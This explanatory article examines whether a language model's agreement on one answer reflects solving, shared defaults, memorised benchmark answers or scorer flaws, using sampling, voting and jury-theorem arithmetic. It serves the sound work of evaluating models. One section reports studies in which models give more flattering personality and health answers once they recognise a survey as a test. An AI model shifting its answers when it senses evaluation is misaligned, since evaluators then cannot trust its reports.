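# Does convergence on a single answer show that a language model solved the problem or gamed the test?

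## What convergence on an answer is and what can cause it

Language models are programs that continue text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. If someone asks a model the same question fifty times, the replies will usually differ in wording, but the final answers may be nearly all the same. Convergence means that most replies from one model, or most models in a group, give the same final answer.

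People who test and deploy models rely on convergence because they can measure it easily and without knowing the right answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes the belief that agreement signals correctness as pervasive in companies' evaluation systems, where several models often act as a panel of judges. If forty-eight out of fifty replies end in "B", the model may have worked the problem out. It could also produce "B" every time because models of its kind tend towards B on such questions, because the question and its answer were in the training data, or because some feature of the test gives credit for B without a solution.

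### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks a token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, taking the new token into account.

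The softmax formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Settings usually run from 0 to 2, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), which traces the parameter to work by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski in 1985.

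*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The candidates are actions open to a customer-support program, but the same arithmetic applies to the letters A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question. The first candidate has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2, so fifty draws would give about 43, 32 and 23 As respectively. The model and its scores are the same in all three cases, so an agreement rate means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

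At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated samples then mostly agree because of the setting itself, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return varying output at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to the number and version of the graphics processors and to how many requests the system handles in one batch. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. A single "C" among forty-nine "B"s at temperature 0 may therefore reflect the hardware more than the model's uncertainty about the question.

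When a model writes out its working before answering, the probability of "B" is the total probability of all the texts that end in "B", and those texts may take different routes. Temperature acts on each token along the way and affects the final answer only indirectly. The effect can be small. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions, and the share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. This is weak evidence about agreement on any one question, because individual answers can change while the total stays the same. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), where models gave numerical ratings, a higher temperature mostly changed the format and length of the replies and left the ratings largely stable.

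Users cannot always choose the temperature. The 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) says requests that set the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A tester then has to use samples generated at the service's own setting.

### The modal answer and the agreement rate

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, which lists the answers counted as correct. A program extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with the key, usually by exact match. The score is the share of answers that match. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers report this kind of accuracy even for benchmarks described as reasoning benchmarks, although a matching answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

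The modal answer is the one that comes up most often, and the agreement rate is its share:

C = (samples giving the modal answer) / (all samples).

Suppose that fifty samples on a four-option question give 41 Bs, 5 As, 3 Ds and 1 C. The modal answer is B and the agreement rate is 41/50, or 0.82. The modal answer is correct only if the answer key lists B, but the agreement rate is 0.82 whatever the key lists, because it is calculated without the key. Ding uses this measure, with fifty samples at temperature 1, and calls it "self-consistency". In most other work, that name refers to majority voting, which means taking one model's modal answer as its final answer.

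Some replies contain no answer that the program can read, and testers differ in how they count them. Ding divides by all fifty samples and counts an unreadable reply as incorrect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only the replies that its program could read. If 41 of fifty replies are B and five are unreadable, the share of Bs is 0.82 by Ding's method and 0.91 by the other.

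The number of possible answers matters more. With four options, C cannot fall below 1/4, and with exactly fifty samples it cannot fall below 0.26, because at least thirteen answers must share a letter. Blind guessing would put about 16 of the fifty on the most common letter on average, because random guesses rarely spread evenly. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so fifty samples can all differ, which gives C = 0.02. Fifty blind guesses would seldom include three the same.

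An agreement rate of 0.45 is therefore unimpressive on a four-option question, though it would be striking on an AIME problem. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had an average agreement rate of 0.89 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, and 0.46 on AIME. Part of that gap comes from the floor and part from how hard the problems were for the model, but the two averages alone don't show how much comes from each.

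### Convergence within one model and across models

Fifty samples from one model are draws from the same distribution, so they show how concentrated that distribution is. If training left a mistake in the model, it can affect every sample, and a thousand more samples would only measure the concentration more precisely.

For a group of models, the agreement rate is the share of models that give the group's modal answer. It can differ from a single model's agreement rate across repeated answers. If four models each give a different letter, every time, on the same four-option question, each model's own rate is 1, but the group's rate is 1/4, and at most one model is right. Several models may also each vary their answers and still have the same modal answer.

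Texts from different models seem to vary more than repeated samples from one model. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared open-ended texts by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, and found an average of 0.857 between texts from the same model and 0.750 between texts from different models. Both averages probably overstate how alike the texts are. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), used a similar measure, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of the similarity it measured comes from the texts answering the same prompt. This problem affects the gap between the two averages less, because the texts share a prompt in both comparisons.

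Raw agreement between models also needs a correction for accuracy. Two models that each get 90% of a test right, with independent errors, will agree on at least 81% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong answer. With four options and random mistakes, that would happen a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* takes five samples from each model, pairs every sample of one with every sample of the other, and counts the pairs in which both are wrong in the same way, leaving out those in which both are right.

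Such overlaps can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on a benchmark of Colombian law and found that the models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Solving the problem cannot explain this convergence, because the shared answers were wrong.

### Four causes behind one answer

Nwadike and colleagues quote an item from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The question is which fallacy consists of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The options are (A) appeal to ignorance, (B) double negative, (C) equivocation and (D) burden of proof, and the answer key lists A. Suppose a model answers A in 48 of 50 samples. Its agreement rate is 0.96, and the benchmark counts its most common answer as correct.

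The model may have solved the problem, which on this item means having some grasp of the four terms and matching the description to one of them. A person who had never met the term could not derive it from the question, which is why Nwadike and colleagues use the item to illustrate recall. But recalling a definition is different from recalling the item. A student who knows what an appeal to ignorance is can also answer other questions about it, and "solving" here includes that kind of knowledge.

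A shared default would produce the same agreement. "Appeal to ignorance" may be the phrase that models give whenever a question mentions fallacies and evidence, right or wrong, and on this item it happens to be right. Models from different companies might share defaults for several reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors were strongly correlated across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests three explanations, but did not test them against each other: training on much the same public internet, similar training on human ratings, and a similar basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, and that the trend is stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. This is some evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an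 assistant, contributes to the similarity. Ding notes that post-training can also concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though he does not claim to have shown that it did so in his data. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 gave near-uniform replies even to opinion survey questions, which have no right answer, and called this the "correct answer" effect.

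A model may also converge on an answer because it has memorised it. The item is public, so copies of it, with the answer attached, may well have been in the training data. In the plainest form of this contamination, the model reproduces the stored answer without working through the question. There is no sharp line between milder forms and legitimate learning. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still need to reason to solve another problem of that type, whereas the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, even if the problem is new.

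Finally, the item or the scorer may let a model get credit without solving the problem. A model that favours the first option, a tendency Ding calls an option-position prior, gets this item right whatever the options contain. A crude scoring program might take the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone in the reply. It would then count a reply that opens with "A lack of evidence" as an answer of A, whatever the reply goes on to conclude. If all fifty replies open that way, the agreement rate is 1, even though the model may not have chosen an option at all.

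In every one of these cases, the record could show 48 As out of fifty samples and one correct answer. Changing the item helps to tell the causes apart, because they then lead to different answers. More samples of the same item would not help, and neither would testing other models, which may have the same defaults or have trained on the same web page. The table shows three changes, each made separately to the original item.

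| What produces the A | "Appeal to ignorance" and "burden of proof" swap places | The same question in new words | A new question, to which "equivocation" (C) is the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | D | A | C |
| A shared default for "appeal to ignorance" | D | A | A |
| A memorised key | A if training stored the letter, D if it stored the words | A, less reliably as the wording moves away | A while the item still resembles the original, otherwise scattered |
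| A lean towards the first option | A | A | A |

Only the new question distinguishes solving from all the other causes. Swapping the options doesn't distinguish solving from a shared default, because in both cases the model still chooses "appeal to ignorance" after it moves. But if the model has already failed the new question, the tester needs the swap to tell a default from a lean towards the first option. To check whether the crude scorer caused the agreement, the tester can read the replies, or have the model put its letter in a fixed place, and see whether the agreement remains.

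Nwadike and colleagues similarly classify ways of reaching an answer by how much the question can change before each one stops working. Memorisation, as they define it, typically works only if the wording changes little, while a learned association still works when the question is paraphrased. In their example of an association, a question asks where Sammy might go to find people. The right option is "populated areas", and the wrong ones include "the desert". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to answer it. If the question asked where Sammy could get away from people, the same link would still favour "populated areas", although "the desert" would be the better answer.

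These predictions are limited because a model may have memorised the fallacy item and also be able to solve it. A correct answer to the new question then shows that the model has the ability, but not whether it used that ability to produce the original 48 As. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, since the new question may be harder.

Test-gaming means scoring well through a memorised key, a shortcut in the item or a weakness in the scorer. The term does not imply intention. A model that scores well on MMLU because its training data included a page of the answers has gamed the test, even if nobody, including the developer, planned it. When a shared default happens to be right, the model has neither solved the problem nor gamed the test, since the test has no particular flaw.

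The causes can also mix within a single item. Some of the 48 samples may come from a stored answer and others from working the problem out. One sample can also combine causes, as when the model rules out "double negative" and "equivocation" because it knows what they mean, then picks whichever of the remaining two options comes first.

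## Convergence on questions that have no correct answer

Models also converge on questions that have no right answer, such as which tree to name or whether they would rather have a kiss or fifty dollars. Solving cannot explain this agreement, so these questions are useful for testing how much convergence the other causes can produce on their own.

### Fourteen psychology studies

In 2023, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tested whether a language model could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments (*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*). They gave 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments, to an OpenAI model usually called GPT-3.5. They ran each study about 1,000 separate times at temperature 1.0.

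Park and colleagues could not analyse six of the 14 studies as planned, because GPT-3.5's answers hardly varied. One study offered a choice between kissing a favourite film star and receiving $50. In Many Labs 2, 51% of people chose the kiss, but all 520 GPT-3.5 runs did. Another study asked whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. About 17% of people said yes, but none of the 1,030 runs did. Park and colleagues called an answer "correct" if at least 99% of runs gave it, because the model responded as though the question had a right answer.

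They then listed the options in reverse order and ran the questions again.

| Question | Modal answer | Share in the original order | Share in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own political orientation | strongly conservative | 99.6% | 0% |
| Praise for a chairman whose decision did incidental good | a lot of praise | 99.2% | 3.5% |
| A 1% chance of the kiss, or of $50 | the kiss | 100% | 54% |
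| The kiss or $50, for certain | the kiss | 100% | 100% |
| Sign a release for video footage | sign | 99.7% | 92% |
| Blame for a chairman whose decision did incidental harm | a lot of blame | 100% | 94% |
| Push the man in front of the trolley | impermissible | 100% | over 99% |
| Travel to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item | go | 100% | 100% |
| The same, for a discount on an expensive item | go | 100% | over 99% |

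The political scale originally ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs. With the scale reversed, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. It almost always picked the last option in both versions. Someone who ran only the first version might have concluded from the agreement rate of 0.996 that GPT-3.5 had firm political views. In the same runs, GPT-3.5 also rated how much fairness, authority, purity and similar concerns matter to moral judgement. Even when it had described itself as liberal, its ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals.

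The question about a 1% chance of kissing a film star is an intermediate case. All 520 runs chose the kiss when it was listed first, but only 54% did when it was listed second, so both position and content seem to have affected the choice.

The other six answers stayed the same in at least 90% of runs after the order of the options was reversed. The trolley answer also stayed the same when the prompt gave the model a random person to play, such as a 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, and all 982 runs still called the push impermissible. Option order cannot explain these six answers, which look more like defaults tied to the content of the question. On knowledge benchmarks, too, changing the option order can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

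GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Park and colleagues could not tell whether its uniform answers came from the training data, later fine-tuning, or something OpenAI did to the inputs and outputs.

### The One-Word Census

Newer models converge in the same way. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 96 short prompts to 105 models, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1.0. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026. A typical prompt was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only."

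In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. "Oak" was 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In the median category, the top answer made up 58% of replies, and for virtues the top answer, "honesty", made up only 23%. One prompt just asked for a word, without naming a category. "Serendipity" made up 46% of those replies, and "apple", in second place, about 5%.

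"Oak" still came first in 95% of the replies without the one-word limit, so the limit did not create that result. The limit does matter for some names. When asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly gave Picasso, but in free replies the most common painter was Vincent van Gogh.

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unexpected the answer is given what all the other models said:

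s(a) = −log₂ [ (times other models gave answer a + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of distinct answers) ].

Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there are ten distinct answers. Then "oak" scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/842), or about 9.7 bits. Adding 1 to the numerator keeps that second score from being infinite. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

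A model's score is its average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.00 bits, and Phi-4, a small open model, had the highest, at 5.30 bits. The most conventional models were mainly assistants from large developers, so the convergence is not limited to weak or obscure systems.

Models that avoid the top answer often agree on the second one. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup". When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian". So a model that avoids the most common answer may still be following a shared default.

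Models converge far more than word frequency would predict. Parikh took every answer that any model gave in a category and calculated the modal answer's share if models drew from that list in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text. That share would be 12% on average, but the actual share was 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetables, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. More common words tended to get more answers within a category, but frequency rarely determined the modal answer.

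That test uses a word's overall frequency, which differs from how often people offer it as an example of a tree. Models might still be copying the second frequency, so a comparison with people is relevant here. Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky's 2004 norms record which examples American students gave first for a category. In 18 of the 20 categories that overlap with the census, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the top answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of student replies. Only 31% of students named "oak" as their first tree. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of students, but models named it in only three of 828 answers.

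The two procedures differ, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave one. Students at American universities are also a narrow group, though a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. The gap remains when each model is counted once instead of eight times. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then took 75% of the models' votes, against 34% for people. The models' top answer matched the human one in only five of those categories, so the models' convergence is not just a stronger version of the human pattern.

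Parikh could switch off the reasoning before the answer in 25 of the models. Their average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 with it, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional with reasoning on. Written working can therefore increase convergence even when there is nothing to work out, which matters to anyone who treats long working as a sign of solving.

### Longer answers and the measurement dispute

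People usually ask models for more than one word, and longer texts are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chat logs. Their main results cover 25 models. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. The average similarity among replies from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some replies were identical. For example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

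Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar replies with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between replies to different prompts, which is close to 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* objects that texts are alike partly because they answer the same prompt, which makes 0.1 a low bar. To see how much this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

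This weakens the evidence but does not remove it. In the original data, pairs of replies to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison across prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

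Exact matching avoids the threshold problem. Two replies count as the same answer only if they are the same word, so "oak" and "elm" are different answers however close their embeddings are. But this limits the census to single words, and readers can't infer from it how similar two essays will be.

Labelling each reply by its content is a compromise between the two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5%. In 2,150 replies that Jiang and colleagues supplied, the figure was 90.2%. So replies about time do converge, but on one idea rather than the two, river and weaver, that the original paper described. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so other topics may converge less.

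### Where in training the shared answers appear

Post-training usually has several stages. Developers first train the base model, which only continues text, on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). They may then train it on comparisons between better and worse replies, and after that use reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. A few open projects publish the model after each stage, so Parikh could give every version the same 96 prompts and see when the answers moved towards those of the 105 models.

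Most of the convergence happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B scored 5.88 bits and gave the panel's most common answer 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 2.44 bits and gave that answer 54% of the time. The later stages brought it only to 2.15 bits and 57%. A smaller OLMo model followed the same pattern. Tülu 3 8B also changed most at this stage, falling from 8.69 to 5.62 bits, but then rose slightly to 5.92.

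The jump exaggerates how much fine-tuning changed the model's preferences, because a base model often continues the prompt without answering it, so part of the change is just learning to answer. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities that each version gave to the panel's most common answers, about six per category. The 32B base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. After supervised fine-tuning, that share was still 68%, but the probability of the most common answer, relative to the other candidates, had risen from 0.44 to 0.58. Pretraining had apparently supplied the preference, and fine-tuning made the model act on it more consistently.

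"Serendipity", by contrast, never appeared in the 32B base model's 199 valid answers, but it was the top answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%. The word appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, some of which showed a made-up random-word tool that returned it more often than any other word. Those examples may explain the change, but nobody has retrained the model without them to see whether the word disappears. The later training stages also reduced its share to 2%, far below the 46% in the main panel.

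Studies disagree somewhat about which training stage produces the convergence. Parikh cites work by Fortier, Chen and West that also finds convergence after supervised fine-tuning and traces it back to the base model. Parikh also cites a paper by Liu that uses a different measure and finds that similarity among a single model's outputs arises at the later preference stage. The question is open for commercial models because outsiders cannot test the intermediate versions.

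Post-training does not always make a model more conventional. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score in the census. Shared defaults therefore depend on how developers post-train a model.

### Do models treat surveys as tests?

Another possible cause, suggested by the "correct answer" label, is that a model recognises a survey as a kind of test and gives the answers that make a good impression. Psychologists call this social desirability bias when people do it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias with a 100-item personality questionnaire. They asked one question at a time in some runs and up to 20 together in others, starting a new session for each batch. A model can recognise a personality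 test more easily from a batch of questions than from a single one.

As the batches grew, the answers moved towards traits that people generally admire. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. All eight models shifted in the same direction, though Llama 2 barely did.

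Prompt length alone does not seem to explain the shift. When Salecha and colleagues asked GPT-4 one question at a time and told it that the question came from a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as when they asked five questions together. The effect persisted when they paraphrased the questions, shuffled them or changed the temperature, so a memorised answer sheet or a fixed question order seems an unlikely cause. Reversing the wording of every item, so that agreement meant the opposite, roughly halved the effect. Some of the shift may therefore have come from a tendency to agree with any statement.

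O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar pattern with different questionnaires and four newer models. The models had to answer as a random member of the public. When all the questions appeared together, their answers were significantly healthier in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's average score on a depression questionnaire, where 27 is the worst result, fell from 17.5 to 5.6. But on an alcohol questionnaire, the same model's answers indicated more drinking when all the questions appeared together. O'Malley notes that the longer prompt might have pushed the models towards a clinical style of answer, and the experiment cannot separate this from an effect of being evaluated.

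Later models still give flattering personality profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 for neuroticism over 20 runs, compared with 3.04 for people, and its answers varied much less than people's do. Its extraversion was about the human average. This doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have answered differently if nothing had suggested a personality test.

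Social desirability plausibly explains the trolley verdict, and perhaps some other survey answers. It does not explain why nearly every model names an oak, or why GPT-3.5 switched from strongly conservative to strongly liberal when the list was reversed.

### When the default is also the right answer

None of these experiments measures how often a default decides the answer to an exam question. The 28 categories with near-total agreement don't show what proportion of benchmark questions behave this way, because when a question has a right answer, the model can base its answer on more than a default. Arbitrary defaults also cannot produce a high score over a long test, because defaults unrelated to the answer key would match it on about a quarter of four-option questions.

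On a single question, however, a model's default answer can easily match the correct one. In Parikh's census, 96% of the replies to "Name a mountain" were "Everest". If asked for the highest mountain on Earth, the models would presumably have agreed on Everest again, this time correctly. Asking instead for the second-highest mountain, for example, would help to show whether they had used the word "highest".

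## Working out how much agreement supports an answer

Agreement between samples often goes with correct answers, and a widely used method depends on this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their working, drew 40 samples per question and took a "majority vote", choosing the most common final answer even if fewer than half the samples gave it.

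"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" proposes sampling several solutions to a problem and choosing the most common answer. It hypothesizes that different correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. One of its examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

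Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of LaMDA, a smaller Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7%. On questions about whether a coin still showed heads after four flips, voting raised LaMDA's score only from 72.4% to 73.5%. This fits the explanation, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem can scatter and the coin question has only one wrong answer, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Wang and colleagues also found that the agreement rate rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but the method and its reasoning are still in use.

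### The vote finds the modal answer

Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and a model gives the correct one in 30% of samples and each of the seven wrong ones in 10%. With enough samples, the correct answer wins the vote, even though 70% of the samples are wrong. If one wrong answer instead appears in 40% of samples and the correct one still appears in 30%, the wrong answer wins. A single sample is right 30% of the time in both cases, so a tester can't tell from accuracy alone whether voting will help. That also depends on whether the correct answer is more common than every wrong one.

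List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the general version of this for elections. If voters choose independently, and each is more likely to pick the correct option than any other single option, the chance that the correct option wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. In one of their examples, each voter picks among four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The 40% option finishes alone in first place with probability 0.51 with 11 votes, 0.77 with 51 and 0.98 with 301.

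List and Goodin assume that the 40% option is correct, but the arithmetic is the same if the 30% option is correct instead. In that case, taking more samples lowers accuracy, from 30% for a single sample to less than 2% for a vote of 301.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. They study the problem because some training methods reward a model for matching its own majority. One source is sampling variation, where a limited number of samples happens to put the model's less likely answer in front. If ρ is the chance that a sample is correct and m is the number of samples, the probability of this is at most

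exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

The other source of error is that the model's most probable answer may be wrong, which taking more samples cannot correct. With 301 samples, the majority vote is wrong at most 0.24% of the time if ρ = 0.6, but right at most 0.24% of the time if ρ = 0.4. The samples alone generally cannot show a tester which case applies, because a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong.

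### Condorcet's jury theorem and its two conditions

The mathematics of voting on a matter of fact goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It covers a choice between two options, such as guilty and innocent. If jurors are right or wrong independently of each other, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time for 11 jurors, 93% for 51 and 98% for 101. If the jurors are right only 40% of the time, larger juries are less likely to be right, and a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

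The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still fail to be independent, because they may make correlated mistakes after hearing the same misleading witness or learning the same method. Holding those shared influences fixed, for instance by considering only trials with that witness, can restore independence. But in those trials the jurors are probably wrong more often than right, so the competence condition fails. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions, and realistic cases almost never satisfy both for the same set of trials.

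When a language model answers one fixed question fifty times, the samples are independent, or nearly so, but its chance of being right on that question might be 5%. Its average chance of being right across a whole benchmark might be 70%, but the samples are then no longer independent, because if the first sample on a question is wrong, the second probably is too. Someone who treats fifty matching answers as overwhelming proof is assuming both the average accuracy and the independence, which don't hold at the same time.

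Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, show that assuming equal accuracy on every question and independent samples can greatly underestimate how often the most common answer is wrong. They simulated these assumptions using Ding's samples from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The simulation predicted that the most common answer would be wrong at most 0.6% of the time in three of four sets of results, and 8.8% of the time in the fourth. The actual rate was between 42% and 60%.

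They then gave each simulated question its own favoured wrong answers, estimated from other runs on the same question. For GPT-4.1, this reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong on GPQA Diamond, and 59–78% on AIME. For five models with public weights, it reproduced essentially all of it on both benchmarks. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore looks like repeated draws from a distribution that is fixed for each question. It is unclear why GPT-4.1 showed more agreement than the simulation, since its samples were collected differently from those of the other five models.

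Dietrich and List's version of the jury theorem, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), fits this situation better than Condorcet's. They proved that when all jurors see the same evidence, increasing the number of jurors brings the chance of a correct majority closer to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this generalises to any shared influence, and a very large group does only as well as "the facts" allow. When the votes are samples from one model, the limit is the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. If that share is 70%, voting with a million samples per question gives a score of 70%.

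### What ten matching answers are worth

Bayes' rule turns these points into a calculation. The probability that a modal answer is right, given the agreement behind it, is

P(right | agreement) = P(right) × P(agreement | right) / [P(right) × P(agreement | right) + P(wrong) × P(agreement | wrong)].

The numbers in the two calculations below are invented. In both, a model answers four-option questions ten times each and gives the same answer to one of them all ten times.

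Suppose first that every sample is right with probability 0.7 on every question, that each of the three wrong options has probability 0.1, and that all samples are independent. Ten samples are all right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and all give the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1¹⁰, or 0.0000000003. If ten samples agree, the odds that their answer is right are therefore about 94 million to one.

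Those assumptions also imply that only about 3% of questions will produce ten matching answers. A tester can check that without an answer key. If half the questions produce ten matching answers, the assumptions are false and no longer support the figure of 94 million.

Now suppose instead that the model settles on one answer per question. Its modal answer is right on 70% of questions. All ten samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, that gives:

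| | All ten agree | Some disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Modal answer wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the 68 unanimous answers, 56 are right, so the probability that a unanimous answer is right is 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. Unanimity is still informative because it is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, which doubles the odds from 7:3 to 14:3. When the samples disagree, the probability drops to 14/32, or 44%. But odds of 14:3 are far lower than the 94 million to one in the other calculation, even though the average accuracy is 70% in both.

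Further samples add almost nothing in the second case. If the model gives its most common answer 99% of the time on its unanimous questions, whether or not that answer is right, then an eleventh or fiftieth "B" is equally likely under both hypotheses and does not change the odds.

More samples can, however, reveal a difference if the model gives its wrong answers slightly less consistently than its right ones. An answer that comes up in 90% of samples is unanimous over ten samples about 35% of the time, but over fifty samples only about 0.5% of the time. One that comes up in 99% of samples is unanimous over fifty about 61% of the time. Further sampling stops helping once the tester knows the agreement rate accurately, and it never exposes a wrong answer that the model gives as consistently as a right one.

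### Agreement among several models

Answers from different models are more independent than repeated samples from one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem, then chose among them either by Qwen's own majority vote or by the majority vote of a panel of four models from different developers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance. Liu's explanation is that the panel helps where the models make different mistakes.

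A simple formula gives a sense of how much their shared mistakes cost. Score each model's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that all n models have the same accuracy, so their scores have the same variance v, and that every pair has the same correlation r across questions. The variance of the panel's average score is then

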